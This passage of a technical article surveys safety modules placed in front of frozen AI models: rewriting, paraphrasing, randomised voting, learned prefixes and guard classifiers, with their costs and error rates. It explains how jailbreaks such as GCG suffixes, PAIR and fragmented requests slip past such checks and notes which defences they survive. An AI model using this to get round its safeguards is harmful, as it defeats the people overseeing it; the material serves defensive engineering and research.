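# Safety modules placed in front of a frozen AI model: cost, control and limits

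## What a safety module in front of a frozen model is, and when to use one

A safety module is a component that rewrites, screens or blocks what passes between an AI model and the people or programs that use it. The model is frozen, meaning nobody changes its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it responds to any input. Engineers also call these modules guardrails, safeguards or safety classifiers. The models they protect are mostly large language models, which take in text (and often images) and write text.

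Modules are common because many of the people responsible for an AI product cannot alter the model inside it. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) describes two such situations, one in which the model is a managed service from another company and one in which internal rules and infrastructure prevent changes to its weights. Companies that could retrain their own models use modules too. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, screens requests to Claude Fable 5 with separate classifiers, in addition to training the model itself for safety.

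In Abdulkadir's notation the unprotected model is a function. A user's prompt $u$ and the operator's standing instructions $s$ (the system prompt) go in, and the frozen model $f$, with weights $\theta$, returns a response $r$:

$$r = f_\theta(s, u)$$

A module can change $s$ or $u$ before the call, block the call, or score the pair $(u, r)$ afterwards and replace $r$ with a refusal. None of these changes $\theta$.

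### The path of one request

When someone types a question into a chat application, the application's server adds the system prompt and passes on the combined text. Software then splits the text into tokens, the short pieces (often a word or part of a word) that a language model processes. At this point, before the model has processed anything, a safety module can reword the request, add to it or reject it. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), an open-source platform, supports the two usual arrangements, as a gateway that all traffic passes through or as a separate service that the application calls. Each request can have its own sensitivity settings.

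The model then works in two phases. In the reading phase, or prefill, it processes the tokens of the request together. In the writing phase, or decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time, with each new token depending on everything before it. Both phases generate activations, the intermediate values that each layer of the network computes and passes to the next. A module that runs alongside the model can read these values as they form. *PGuard* (2026), a module from Alibaba's AAIG group, does so in both phases. It classifies the request before the answer begins, then scores the answer as the model writes it.

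Most chat applications stream, showing each piece of the answer as soon as the model produces it. The time to first token is the wait between sending a request and seeing the first piece. It includes network delay, any check that has to finish before the model starts, and the reading phase. Streaming also weakens any check on the finished answer, because the user has already read it by then. An output check therefore has to score the text as it appears, or the application has to hold the answer back. Anthropic's first system of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), paired a classifier on the request with another on the streaming answer. The request classifier could also catch attempts to get around the answer classifier.

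For a service with an external filter at each end, *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) writes the total time as a sum:

$$L = T_{\text{pf}} + T_{\text{llm}} + T_{\text{rf}} + 2T_{\text{net}}$$

The total time for a turn is the sum of the time taken by the prompt filter, the model and the response filter, plus the network time that each filter adds. The paper cites measurements of 4 to 1,430 ms per turn for different guard models, so the added delay can be imperceptible or well over a second.

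### Scores, errors and attacks

A module that screens requests usually scores how likely each one is to be harmful and acts when the score is above a threshold the operator picks. A harmless request that scores above the threshold is a false positive, and a harmful one that scores below it is a false negative. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. This direction is easy to get wrong. Abdulkadir's "strict" filter was more permissive than his "mild" one, because it replaced only answers that scored 0.8 or more, while the mild filter replaced those that scored 0.5 or more. The module can refuse a flagged request or use a fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model.

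Some false negatives are accidents, but attackers cause others deliberately. A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging requests that gets past a system's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term universal jailbreak for a strategy that works consistently on most of the harmful queries in a domain, such as chemical weapons. Universal jailbreaks are more dangerous because a narrower one may give an attacker only a single answer. Red-teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs try to find such weaknesses before attackers do. Anthropic's researchers report more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming on the systems in that paper.

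### Three kinds of module, and what each one needs

A rewriting module changes the request, or adds instructions to it, before the model reads it. A guard model is a separate model that reads a request or an answer and scores how harmful it is. A probe is a small classifier that takes the frozen model's activations as input. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) points out that the operator therefore doesn't have to process the same text again in another model.

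An operator who can reach the model only through a company's interface can use a guard model, and can rewrite requests as long as the rewrite is ordinary text. The operator normally can't use probes, because they need the model's activations and such an interface usually returns only the answer. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) uses this to argue for its own standalone guard, and adds that a probe cannot reject a request before the protected model starts to read it. The second point is true but often minor, since reading the request may take only a small part of the total computation.

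One group of rewriting modules also can't be used through a text interface. *Patching LLM Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a "patch" that is a prefix of 50 learned vectors, placed before the numerical form of the request inside the model. Users can't type these vectors, but whoever runs the model can install them in a moment, and they add only 0.003% to the parameter count of Llama-2-7B.

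### Adding a module or retraining the model

The alternative to a module is further training that changes the model's weights, usually on examples of good and bad answers. This requires access to the weights, and most of the strongest models are closed, so their customers cannot improve them directly, as *DecipherGuard* (2025) notes. Arif and colleagues add that further training also requires large computing budgets and long validation. Their own method still has some of these requirements, because it trains the patch to imitate a safer version of the same model, which somebody has to produce first. The patch removes only the wait for that version's release.

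The clearest advantage of modules is how quickly they can be updated. Arif and colleagues say major model releases happen once or twice a year. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, also object to retraining a model for every new safety concern.

The best public example of the faster route is Anthropic's response to a flaw in Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier against the reported technique, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*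 (Poireault, 2026) also reports that users regained access on 1 July, with flagged requests going to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Lacsina wrote in *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed* that the underlying model had not fundamentally changed.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but concedes that it flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Both claims are the company's own, and the 99% refers to one known technique, which is much easier to block than whatever an attacker tries next. Still, the process took less than three weeks, including a government review, which is far shorter than the usual gap between model releases.

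How quickly a safety module can be repaired also affects what a company can release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The company then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it. In Anthropic's own tests, the new version cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

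Probes have this advantage only while the underlying model stays the same. A probe is trained on one model's activations, and a new version of the model may produce different ones. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies this by fitting a probe and its threshold on one model, updating the model, and applying the old probe and threshold unchanged to the new activations. Operators should expect to recheck a probe, and perhaps refit it, at every model update. *DecipherGuard* criticizes safety training for a similar reason, since developers have to repeat it for each new version.

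Once the developer has paid for retraining, the safer model costs no more to run than the old one, whereas a module adds computation to every request. The amount depends heavily on the kind of module. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues at Apple (2025) found that a separate guard the same size as their 7-billion-parameter model added 100% to the computation. Small add-on networks that reused the model's activations added less than 1%, and the best of these detected unsafe content better than the full-size guard on three of four test sets and slightly worse on the fourth. *PGuard* reports an end-to-end overhead of 0.82% to 2.26% on a model with 122 billion parameters. The lower running cost is therefore a reason to retrain mainly when the alternative is a separate guard model.

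A safety module usually affects ordinary answers less than safety training does. Safety training changes the model's behaviour on every input and often lowers its performance on unrelated tasks, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. *Sysformer* (2025) adds that fine-tuning generalises unpredictably, may erase useful knowledge, and often leads the model to refuse harmless requests. A screening module does not change the answers to requests it judges safe, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, counts this among the main reasons to prefer one.

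Krishna and colleagues switched on extra safety behaviour only when a classifier judged a request unsafe. The model kept 98% of its score on MT-Bench, a test of general instruction-following, and its alignment tax was 8 percentage points lower than with standard safety fine-tuning.

The rewriting module is the exception, because if it alters every request, it can alter every answer. Its operator therefore has to test ordinary quality much as after retraining. Screening harms only the small group of users whose harmless requests are flagged, who get a refusal or a weaker model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's earlier system refused 0.38% of production traffic and the newer one 0.05%, again based on the company's own measurements.

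Removing the module returns the frozen model to its original state, with only the safety training its developer gave it. This is convenient for an operator, who can withdraw a bad update without leaving any trace in the model. But it is also the main objection to relying on modules alone if misuse is a concern, because a copy of the weights can be run without the module. Safety training is part of every copy, although it isn't permanent either. Arif and colleagues produced the vulnerable models for one of their experiments by fine-tuning on harmless instructions.

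### The capabilities stay where they were

A safety module removes nothing from the model, which is both its appeal and its weakness. One set of weights can serve customers under different rules, which Islam and Surdeanu consider necessary because standards for acceptable content vary by region, culture and organisation. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5 as one underlying model with two sets of safeguards.

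The module leaves the model's weights unchanged, so an attacker who gets past it can use the same model, though the jailbreak may make its answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreak methods that scatter a request in fragments and disguise the answer, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap between the two results is worrying, and the researchers expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less. Anthropic writes that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any model, and it combines classifiers with safety training and later analysis of usage patterns.

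A safety module is a natural choice when the operator can't modify the model's weights, when the rules change more often than the model does, or when different groups of users need different rules. It is a poor choice as the only safeguard if the weights will be handed to others, because anyone who has them can run the model without the module.

An imaginary service, with numbers invented for illustration, receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. That is one harmful request in every 10,000, and it leaves 999,900 harmless requests a day on which a module can make a mistake. Without a module, the service's time to first token is 400 ms. How much an added delay matters depends on how long users already wait. Abdulkadir's filter took about 0.1 seconds, which hardly matters when his model needed about 8 seconds for a full answer. In the imaginary service, a check of the same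 length that had to finish before the model started would increase the time to first token by a quarter.

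## Changing the request before the model reads it

The idea behind rewriting modules comes from image recognition. Researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier name the wrong object in a photograph. An obvious remedy was to clean every image before classifying it.

### What happened with images

Many of the early cleaning methods failed. In 2018 one team proposed five, including cropping, JPEG compression and reducing colour depth, and the best of them kept accuracy above 60% under attack. The team tried to break its own methods using full knowledge of how they worked, but couldn't, and attributed this to their randomness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) then described how to bypass each one. Attackers normally use gradients, which show how changing each pixel would affect the result, and the cleaning had made these hard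 to compute. The new attack averaged the gradient over many random draws and used an approximation where a cleaning step had no usable gradient. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) described a consensus that input transformation remained vulnerable.

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, took a different approach, which was to add noise to the image on purpose and then remove it. Their module makes many copies of an image $x$, adds fresh random noise $\delta$ to each, passes each copy through a denoiser $D$ and then the frozen classifier $f$, and returns the most common label:

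$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big[f(D(x+\delta)) = c\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The denoiser only has to remove noise that the defender added, so it doesn't need to recognise the attacker's changes. If the winning label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, no change to the image smaller than $R$ can alter the result:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

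Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, $R$ is about 0.32. In practice the module estimates the two probabilities by sampling, which takes many runs of the classifier.

For changes of up to about 0.5, the share of test images with a guaranteed correct label rose from 4% to 33% on a standard classifier, or to 31% when Salman and colleagues could only query it. A classifier trained to tolerate noise did better than the frozen one, with a guaranteed share of 52% and higher accuracy on clean images (70% against 60%). The guarantee also covers only small changes. If an attacker spread a change of 0.5 evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, each value would move by about a third of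 one brightness step out of 255.

Better denoisers later improved the results. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) used an existing diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, and got stronger guarantees than custom denoisers had given. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) confirms that the guarantee still holds with a denoiser in front. It also notes that ordinary diffusion denoising takes more computation as the number of steps grows, which a single-step version avoids. *Beyond Classification* (2025) points out that the original diffusion work covered only classification. A guarantee about choosing one label from a fixed list doesn't carry over to a model that writes free text.

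The most direct follow-ups to this work protect vision-language models, which take images along with text. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, add noise to an image in small steps. After each step they compare the image's embedding, the vector an image encoder computes from it, with the embedding from the previous step. When the two are nearly the same, they stop adding noise and use a diffusion model to remove it. Earlier methods used the same amount of noise for every image, which wasted time on easy ones.

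Across three models and six datasets, Fu and colleagues report better results than earlier defences on captioning and question answering, and competitive results on classification. They say earlier methods cause a substantial slowdown, which theirs reduces. Their proof covers classification of the noisy image, but not the text that a model writes about the cleaned one. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) noted that nobody had yet broken an earlier diffusion-based defence of the same family, but they saw hints in two analyses that it was hard to attack only because doing so takes a lot of computation.

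### Paraphrasing the request

An attack called GCG prompted much of the work on text. A search program tries thousands of variations until it finds a suffix, usually gibberish, that makes a model comply with a harmful request. To defend against this, Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the request and sent the paraphrase to the frozen model. A paraphrase should preserve the meaning of a normal instruction, but it is unlikely to reproduce 20 nonsensical tokens exactly enough for them to work.

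They found that models usually handled paraphrased instructions well but sometimes gave worse answers. They also limited paraphrases to 100 tokens, which would cut off any long document or program. They therefore recommend paraphrasing only suspicious requests. One way to find these is to measure perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a low probability to a text, as it does with gibberish. Their simplest perplexity filter caught nearly every GCG attack, but also flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions on average. In the imaginary service, this would be roughly 63,000 harmless requests a day. That is far too many to refuse, but if the service paraphrased them instead, every user would still get an answer.

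*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) also reports that, as of late 2023, gradient-based attacks had difficulty with paraphrasing. It calls for attacks designed to get around such defences and for measurements of how much the defences reduce performance. Part of the difficulty is the computation the search requires, which Jain and colleagues estimate at 100,000 to a million times as much for existing text attacks as for attacks on images. An attacker can also avoid the search by disguising a harmful request as a plausible story. The request may keep its meaning when paraphrased, in which case the module gives no protection.

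More recent work uses rewriting against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that a model reads during a task. *PISanitizer* (2025) removes suspected instructions from long texts, and one of its stated goals is to take little time compared with generating the answer. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, includes a defence that paraphrases what the agent reads into neutral, factual language. The rewriter is instructed to copy code, file paths, structured data and numbers word for word. This is sensible because agents need exact file paths, for example, but an attacker could hide an instruction in a code comment, which the rewriter may then copy. For four of the models, *INFUSE* tested the paraphrasing on only seven tasks, so its results for different models are hard to compare.

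### Altered copies and a majority vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted the noise-and-vote procedure to text. They had noticed that GCG suffixes are fragile. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two open models, but changing 10% of a suffix's characters could bring this below 1%. Their module works as follows:

1. It makes $N$ copies of the request and randomly changes a percentage $q$ of the characters in each.
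2. The frozen model answers every copy.
3. A judge, which can be another language model, labels each answer as harmful or harmless.
4. The module takes a majority vote and returns a random answer from the winning side.

Suppose that each altered copy defeats an attack with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A majority of five copies means at least three, so the defence succeeds with probability

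$$\sum_{t=3}^{5}\binom{5}{t}(0.8)^t(0.2)^{5-t} = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 \approx 0.94$$

A majority vote over five copies reduces the attacker's chance of success from 20% to about 6%, but requires five generations instead of one. With eleven copies, the chance would fall to about 1%. Voting helps only when each copy is more likely than not to defeat the attack. If each copy did so with probability 0.4, a majority of five would defeat the attack 32% of the time, compared with 40% for a single copy.

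Robey and colleagues count a tie as harmless, which makes small even numbers of copies surprisingly effective. With two copies, the attack has to work on both, so the defence succeeds with probability 0.96 in the same example. In their tests, using two copies with 10% of the characters replaced cut GCG's success rate from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. With more than six copies, the rate fell below 1% on both models.

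The weak point of this calculation is the assumption that the copies fail independently. The module draws its random changes independently, but the 0.8 may be an average over very different attacks. If altering the characters always defeats 80% of attacks and never defeats the other 20%, all five copies agree every time and the vote still succeeds only 80% of the time. A shared judge creates the same problem, because a type of harmful answer that it fails to recognise will get through on every copy.

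Attacks in ordinary language are the most likely to survive in every altered copy, since a few wrong letters don't hide what a sentence means. In one such attack, PAIR, a second language model keeps rewording a request until the target complies. *SmoothLLM* cut PAIR's success by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. Robey and colleagues' formula for the defense's success rate assumes that an attack fails exactly when at least $k$ characters of its suffix change, an assumption that poorly fits attacks written as persuasive prose.

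They also designed an attack against a simplified version of their defence and found that the attack was no stronger than ordinary GCG. This is encouraging, but the team behind the five image-cleaning methods had also failed to break them.

The five generations can run in parallel, but the module can't stream because it needs the finished answers and the judge's labels before it can return anything. Users of the imaginary service would have to wait for the whole answer instead of seeing the first words after 400 ms. The service would also generate 5,000,000 answers a day.

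Ordinary answers get worse too. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%, and Vicuna's fell from 77.4% to 71.9%. Robey and colleagues suggest avoiding this by answering the original request whenever the vote comes out harmless. They report that this restored normal performance on an instruction-following test and kept similar robustness. The similar robustness is hard to explain, because a GCG attack that fails on the altered copies also produces a harmless vote, and the module would then answer the original request with the working suffix attached. An operator should test this variant before relying on it.

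*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) keeps the vote but replaces random typing errors with rewrites that preserve the meaning, because changing characters lowers performance on ordinary requests too much. It still needs several generations per request.

### Learned prefixes

Paraphrases and misspelled copies are still text, unlike the learned patch of Arif and colleagues. Before a language model processes a request, it looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, called the input embedding. The patch goes in front of these embeddings, and in Llama-2-7B it comes to about 200,000 numbers. Training adjusts only this prefix $P$ and leaves the model's weights $\theta$ alone. It minimises

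$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log p\big(y \mid [P; E_x]; \theta\big)$$

where $E_x$ holds the embeddings of a request $x$ and $y$ is the answer that a safer version of the same model gave to it. In other words, the prefix makes the safer model's answers more likely.

The prefix starts as the embeddings of a plain instruction, such as "Generate safe responses", which worked much better than starting from random numbers. A second stage trains the prefix to favour the safer answer in pairs made up of one answer from the safer model and one from the original. For toxicity, Arif and colleagues kept only pairs that differed clearly in toxicity and whose preferred answer was itself acceptable. The first stage alone produced fluent text with little gain in safety, while the second alone lowered toxicity but damaged the writing.

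They tested the method on three problems, including toxicity and harmful requests. For toxicity, they counted the prompts that drew at least one toxic answer in five attempts. For harmful requests, they counted unsafe answers to 320 requests from a public benchmark, starting from models they had deliberately made too compliant.

| Test and model | Original | With a text instruction | With the prefix | Safer model |
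|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 83.1% | 18.3% | 26.7% |
| Toxicity, Llama-3-8B | 85.8% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 17.5% |
| Toxicity, Aya-23-8B | 88.3% | 90.3% | 1.7% | 7.5% |
| Harmful requests, Gemma2-9B | 68.0% | 40.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, Llama-3-8B | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0% | 0% |

The third problem was gender bias. On all three models in that test, gendered words appeared in at least 40% of the original answers and in none of the answers with the prefix.

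These improvements are large, and much larger than a written instruction achieved. There is much less evidence about the effect on ordinary answers. Arif and colleagues measured fluency and repetition, and the text became less fluent, with perplexity on the toxicity test rising from 8.2 to 13.9 for Llama-3-8B. They don't report how often the patched models refuse harmless requests. This matters most for the 0% results, because they trained that prefix on refusals, and a model that refused everything would also score 0%. They also don't report an attack by someone who knows about the prefix.

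The prefix added 2.5% to the time per answer, compared with 24% for LoRA, a common method that adds small trainable matrices inside the model. LoRA reduced toxicity slightly more (to 0.21, against 0.24 for the prefix). An operator could remove LoRA's extra time by merging its matrices into the weights, but then the model would no longer be frozen.

Prefixes can be combined, but their order matters. With the toxicity prefix first and the bias prefix second, 5.6% of sentences contained gendered words, compared with 28% when the order was reversed.

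The main limitation is access to the model. Customers who use a text interface can't insert the vectors, because the interface does the table lookup itself. Training the prefix requires even more access, since the calculation has to run backwards through the whole frozen model to work out how each number in the prefix should change.

*Sysformer* has the same requirement, but it adapts its prefix to each request. A small network reads the request and adjusts the embeddings of the system prompt, leaving the request itself unchanged. The paper does measure refusals of harmless requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, these fell from 30% to 3.3%, while refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 96.7%. On Zephyr-7B, a model with little safety training, refusals rose from 33% to 93% for harmful requests and from 6.7% to 16.7% for harmless ones. Each figure comes from only 30 requests, so 3.3% is a single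 refusal. Similarity to reference answers on general instructions barely changed, falling from 0.849 to 0.841 on one model and rising from 0.833 to 0.847 on another.

The module did not help against jailbreaks that were absent from its training. After the researchers added six kinds of jailbreak to the training data, average refusal rates across 22 other kinds ranged from 48% to 73% on the four models they list. They report an added time of 21.5 to 27.5 seconds on the test set but don't make clear how many requests this covers, so the delay per request can't be calculated.

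### When rewriting is worth its price

The best argument for paraphrasing is that a harmless request that looks suspicious still gets an answer, though perhaps a slightly worse one, because the module itself doesn't refuse requests. This makes paraphrasing a reasonable response to weak evidence, such as a high perplexity score, that wouldn't justify a refusal.

Paraphrasing is a bad choice for requests that depend on exact wording. If a user asks a model to find the spelling mistakes in a sentence, the paraphrase will probably have corrected them already. A programmer looking for a missing bracket and a lawyer asking about a quoted clause have the same problem. Random character changes are worse, because altering 5% of a 200-character command changes ten characters, and one may be enough to break it. Copying code and quotations unchanged avoids the damage, but an attacker can then use those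 parts of the request.

For a general chat service, paraphrasing only flagged requests is therefore easier to justify than rewriting all traffic. Voting over several copies is harder to justify because it multiplies the computation needed for generation, prevents streaming and is least effective against attacks in ordinary language. A learned prefix adds little enough computation to use on every request if the operator runs the model, but the operator should first measure how many harmless requests it causes the model to refuse.

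## Screening requests with a separate guard model

An operator who paraphrases only suspicious requests still needs a way to find them. A perplexity filter catches gibberish but lets through harmful requests written in fluent English. A guard model scores a request by what the user is asking for.

### From a request to a decision

The guard models in this section range from 22 million to about 120 billion parameters. Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is the easiest to follow because everything it takes in is ordinary text. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe an input template with four parts:

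1. The task, which is to judge either the user's messages or the AI's answers.
2. The policy, a numbered list of harm categories with a plain description of what is safe and unsafe in each.
3. The conversation itself.
4. The output format, which is "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the numbers of any categories violated.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the AI suggests stealing one from a zoo. The guard model should label this exchange "safe" when its task is to judge the user, and "unsafe", under criminal planning, when its task is to judge the AI's answer.

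The descriptions in the policy specify how to classify cases that a category's name leaves unclear. For example, under Llama Guard's self-harm category, if someone expresses an intent to harm themselves, even a supportive answer counts as unsafe unless it links to health resources.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the operator can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score and flag a request $x$ when the score is above a threshold $t$:

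$$s(x) = P(\text{“unsafe”} \mid \text{task}, \text{policy}, x) > t$$

An operator who acts on the word the guard writes is using a score threshold of about 0.5. Other designs compute the score differently but still compare it with a threshold.

Researchers usually compare guards with one of two measures. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged requests that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful requests that the guard flags) at one threshold:

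$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Encoders that score in one pass

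An encoder is a language model that turns text into vectors but does not generate text. With a small classification layer on top, it produces a score in a single pass. Islam and Surdeanu's lightweight explainable guardrail (LEG) comes in three sizes, with 22, 86 and 304 million parameters. On an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, these take 7.8, 8.3 and 14.6 ms per request.

LEG has a second layer that marks the words responsible for the verdict. The existing datasets lacked the word-level labels needed to train it, so Islam and Surdeanu asked GPT-4o-mini both why each prompt was safe and why it was unsafe. They kept only the words it listed in both answers, and only for prompts where it rejected the false premise and accepted the true one. This gave labels for about two thirds of the prompts in two datasets and 86% in the third.

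Hiding the marked words tests whether they affect the verdict. On AEGIS2.0, a dataset of safe and unsafe prompts, hiding the top three words cut the largest model's F1 from 87.8% to 37.8%. This means that the marked words do affect the verdict, but also that the verdict often depends on very few words, which is a common cause of false positives.

XSTest measures how often a guard model flags harmless prompts by mistake. It has 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones. The largest LEG model flagged 1.6% of the harmless prompts after training on the WildGuardMix dataset, but 22% after training on AEGIS2.0. Both versions had the same architecture, so the difference came from the training data.

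LEG takes no written policy as input. Its policy exists only in the labels, so changing it means relabelling examples and retraining. However, LEG may recognise some new topics without retraining. Islam and Surdeanu removed four topics from the training data and tested whether LEG still recognised them. Results for fraud, violence and disinformation hardly changed, but F1 for copyright violations fell from 87.3% to 62.2%, probably because a request to copy a book doesn't sound dangerous.

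Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HoloAegis*, replace training with clustering. A frozen encoder turns each labelled example into a vector of 384 numbers. A standard clustering method then groups the safe and unsafe examples separately and stores up to 300 cluster centres, called anchors, for each side. For a new request with vector $q$, the module finds the $k = 10$ nearest anchors in a set $A$ and computes

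$$U(q; A) = -\tau \log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{a \in N_k(q, A)} e^{(q \cdot a - 1)/\tau}\right)$$

where $N_k(q, A)$ is the set of those ten anchors, $q \cdot a$ is the similarity of two vectors (1 if they point the same way) and $\tau = 0.05$. The value is close to zero when the request is close to the anchors. If its similarity to all ten nearest unsafe anchors is 0.9, $U$ is 0.1 on that side, and if its similarity to the ten nearest safe ones is 0.7, $U$ is 0.3. The final score is the unsafe value minus the safe value, here −0.2. Low scores mean danger, so this module flags requests below its threshold.

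Li and colleagues compared HoloAegis with two guards that are full language models, ShieldGemma (2 billion parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion). The table gives the AUC for each.

| Test set | HoloAegis | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (real chatbot prompts) | 0.962 | 0.862 | 0.963 |
| HarmBench (harmful behaviours) | 0.987 | 0.340 | 0.789 |
| XSTest (alarming but often harmless) | 0.625 | 0.798 | 0.982 |

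HoloAegis beat the 7-billion-parameter guard by 20 points on harmful behaviours but trailed it by 36 on XSTest. Li and colleagues explain that direct requests for harm lie close together in the encoder's space, while the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest differ mainly in context. ShieldGemma did worse than guessing on HarmBench because its list of harms doesn't cover copyright, phishing or psychological manipulation.

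HoloAegis's win on HarmBench is less impressive because its anchors were built from labelled examples of each benchmark, while the other two guards ran with their standard templates. Its loss on XSTest is more informative because it did badly despite this advantage. Both test sets were small, with 320 and 225 prompts. The September 2026 version of the paper withdrew several figures from the first version, including baseline averages that were not comparable.

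Li and colleagues sent the requests HoloAegis was unsure about to WildGuard, a larger guard model. On XSTest this raised the AUC to 0.94, but 96% of the requests went to WildGuard, which leaves little reason to keep HoloAegis. On HarmBench it lowered the AUC to 0.84, because WildGuard was worse than HoloAegis on the requests it received.

HoloAegis needs an encoder as well as the 3.2 MB of anchors it is often described by. On a T4, an older and cheaper chip, the encoder takes 10.4 of the 10.6 ms spent on each request. Clustering therefore avoids training but doesn't make screening faster. To change the policy, the operator relabels the examples and runs the clustering again.

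A guard model can also have a high AUC and still produce many false positives. In one ToxicChat experiment, HoloAegis had an AUC of 0.955, but at a threshold where it caught 90% of toxic prompts, it also flagged 10.8% of harmless ones. In the imaginary service with a million requests a day, it would flag about 108,000 harmless requests daily.

*COGNIT-Guard* uses a 322-million-parameter encoder that reads the request together with a written instruction about what to check. It is designed mainly to avoid flagging legitimate questions that contain alarming terms, such as whether posting radical slogans abroad is a crime under a particular article of Chinese law. Before training on such questions, the encoder flagged 85 of 238 harmless ones. After training, it flagged one and missed 6 of 369 real violations.

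One error in 238 is a rate of 0.42%, but with so few examples the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07% to 2.34%. For the imaginary service, this means between 700 and 23,400 harmless requests wrongly flagged a day. The improvement also didn't carry over to other subjects. On 2,100 general safety questions in Chinese, the specialised training raised the false positive rate from 24.7% to 27.0%. Adding 458 general examples to the training data lowered it to 19.8%, which is still about one harmless question in five.

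COGNIT-Guard runs a first check on a cheaper, ordinary processor before the encoder. In a live test with 130 requests, this check settled 95% of them, which saved time on the encoder's expensive specialised chip. But users waited longer, because the first check took 38.9 ms and the combination averaged 41.6 ms, compared with 21.8 ms for the encoder alone.

### Guards that write a verdict

Llama Guard is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Its policy is part of its input, so an operator can change the policy by editing the list of categories. Inan and colleagues also suggest adding two to four examples per category, or fine-tuning the guard further when the new policy is very different.

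For an operator to be able to change the categories, the guard has to follow the list it receives instead of the one it learned in training. Inan and colleagues encouraged this by altering the training examples. In some, they removed categories that the conversation didn't violate. In others, they removed every category that it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the guard couldn't memorise them. As a result, a question about making explosives should count as safe if the list has no category for it. An operator who shortens the list to save computation therefore also permits whatever the deleted categories covered.

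Generative guards are slower than encoders. Islam and Surdeanu list 59 ms for the smallest Llama Guard 3, which has 1 billion parameters, about four times as long as their largest encoder. *COGNIT-Guard* gives roughly 200 to 600 ms for generative guards with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The guard also has to process the policy text with every request, although software can store and reuse that work if the policy comes before the request and doesn't change.

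Guard models err most predictably on harms that their policy or training data cover poorly. Llama Guard's dataset had 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about suicide and self-harm, and a quarter of the dataset was reserved for testing. ShieldGemma's result on HarmBench is an example of poor policy coverage. Setting a score threshold is also difficult. Li and colleagues found that the first-token probabilities of generative guards bunch together, so a small change in the threshold can change many verdicts.

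### Guards that reason before they answer

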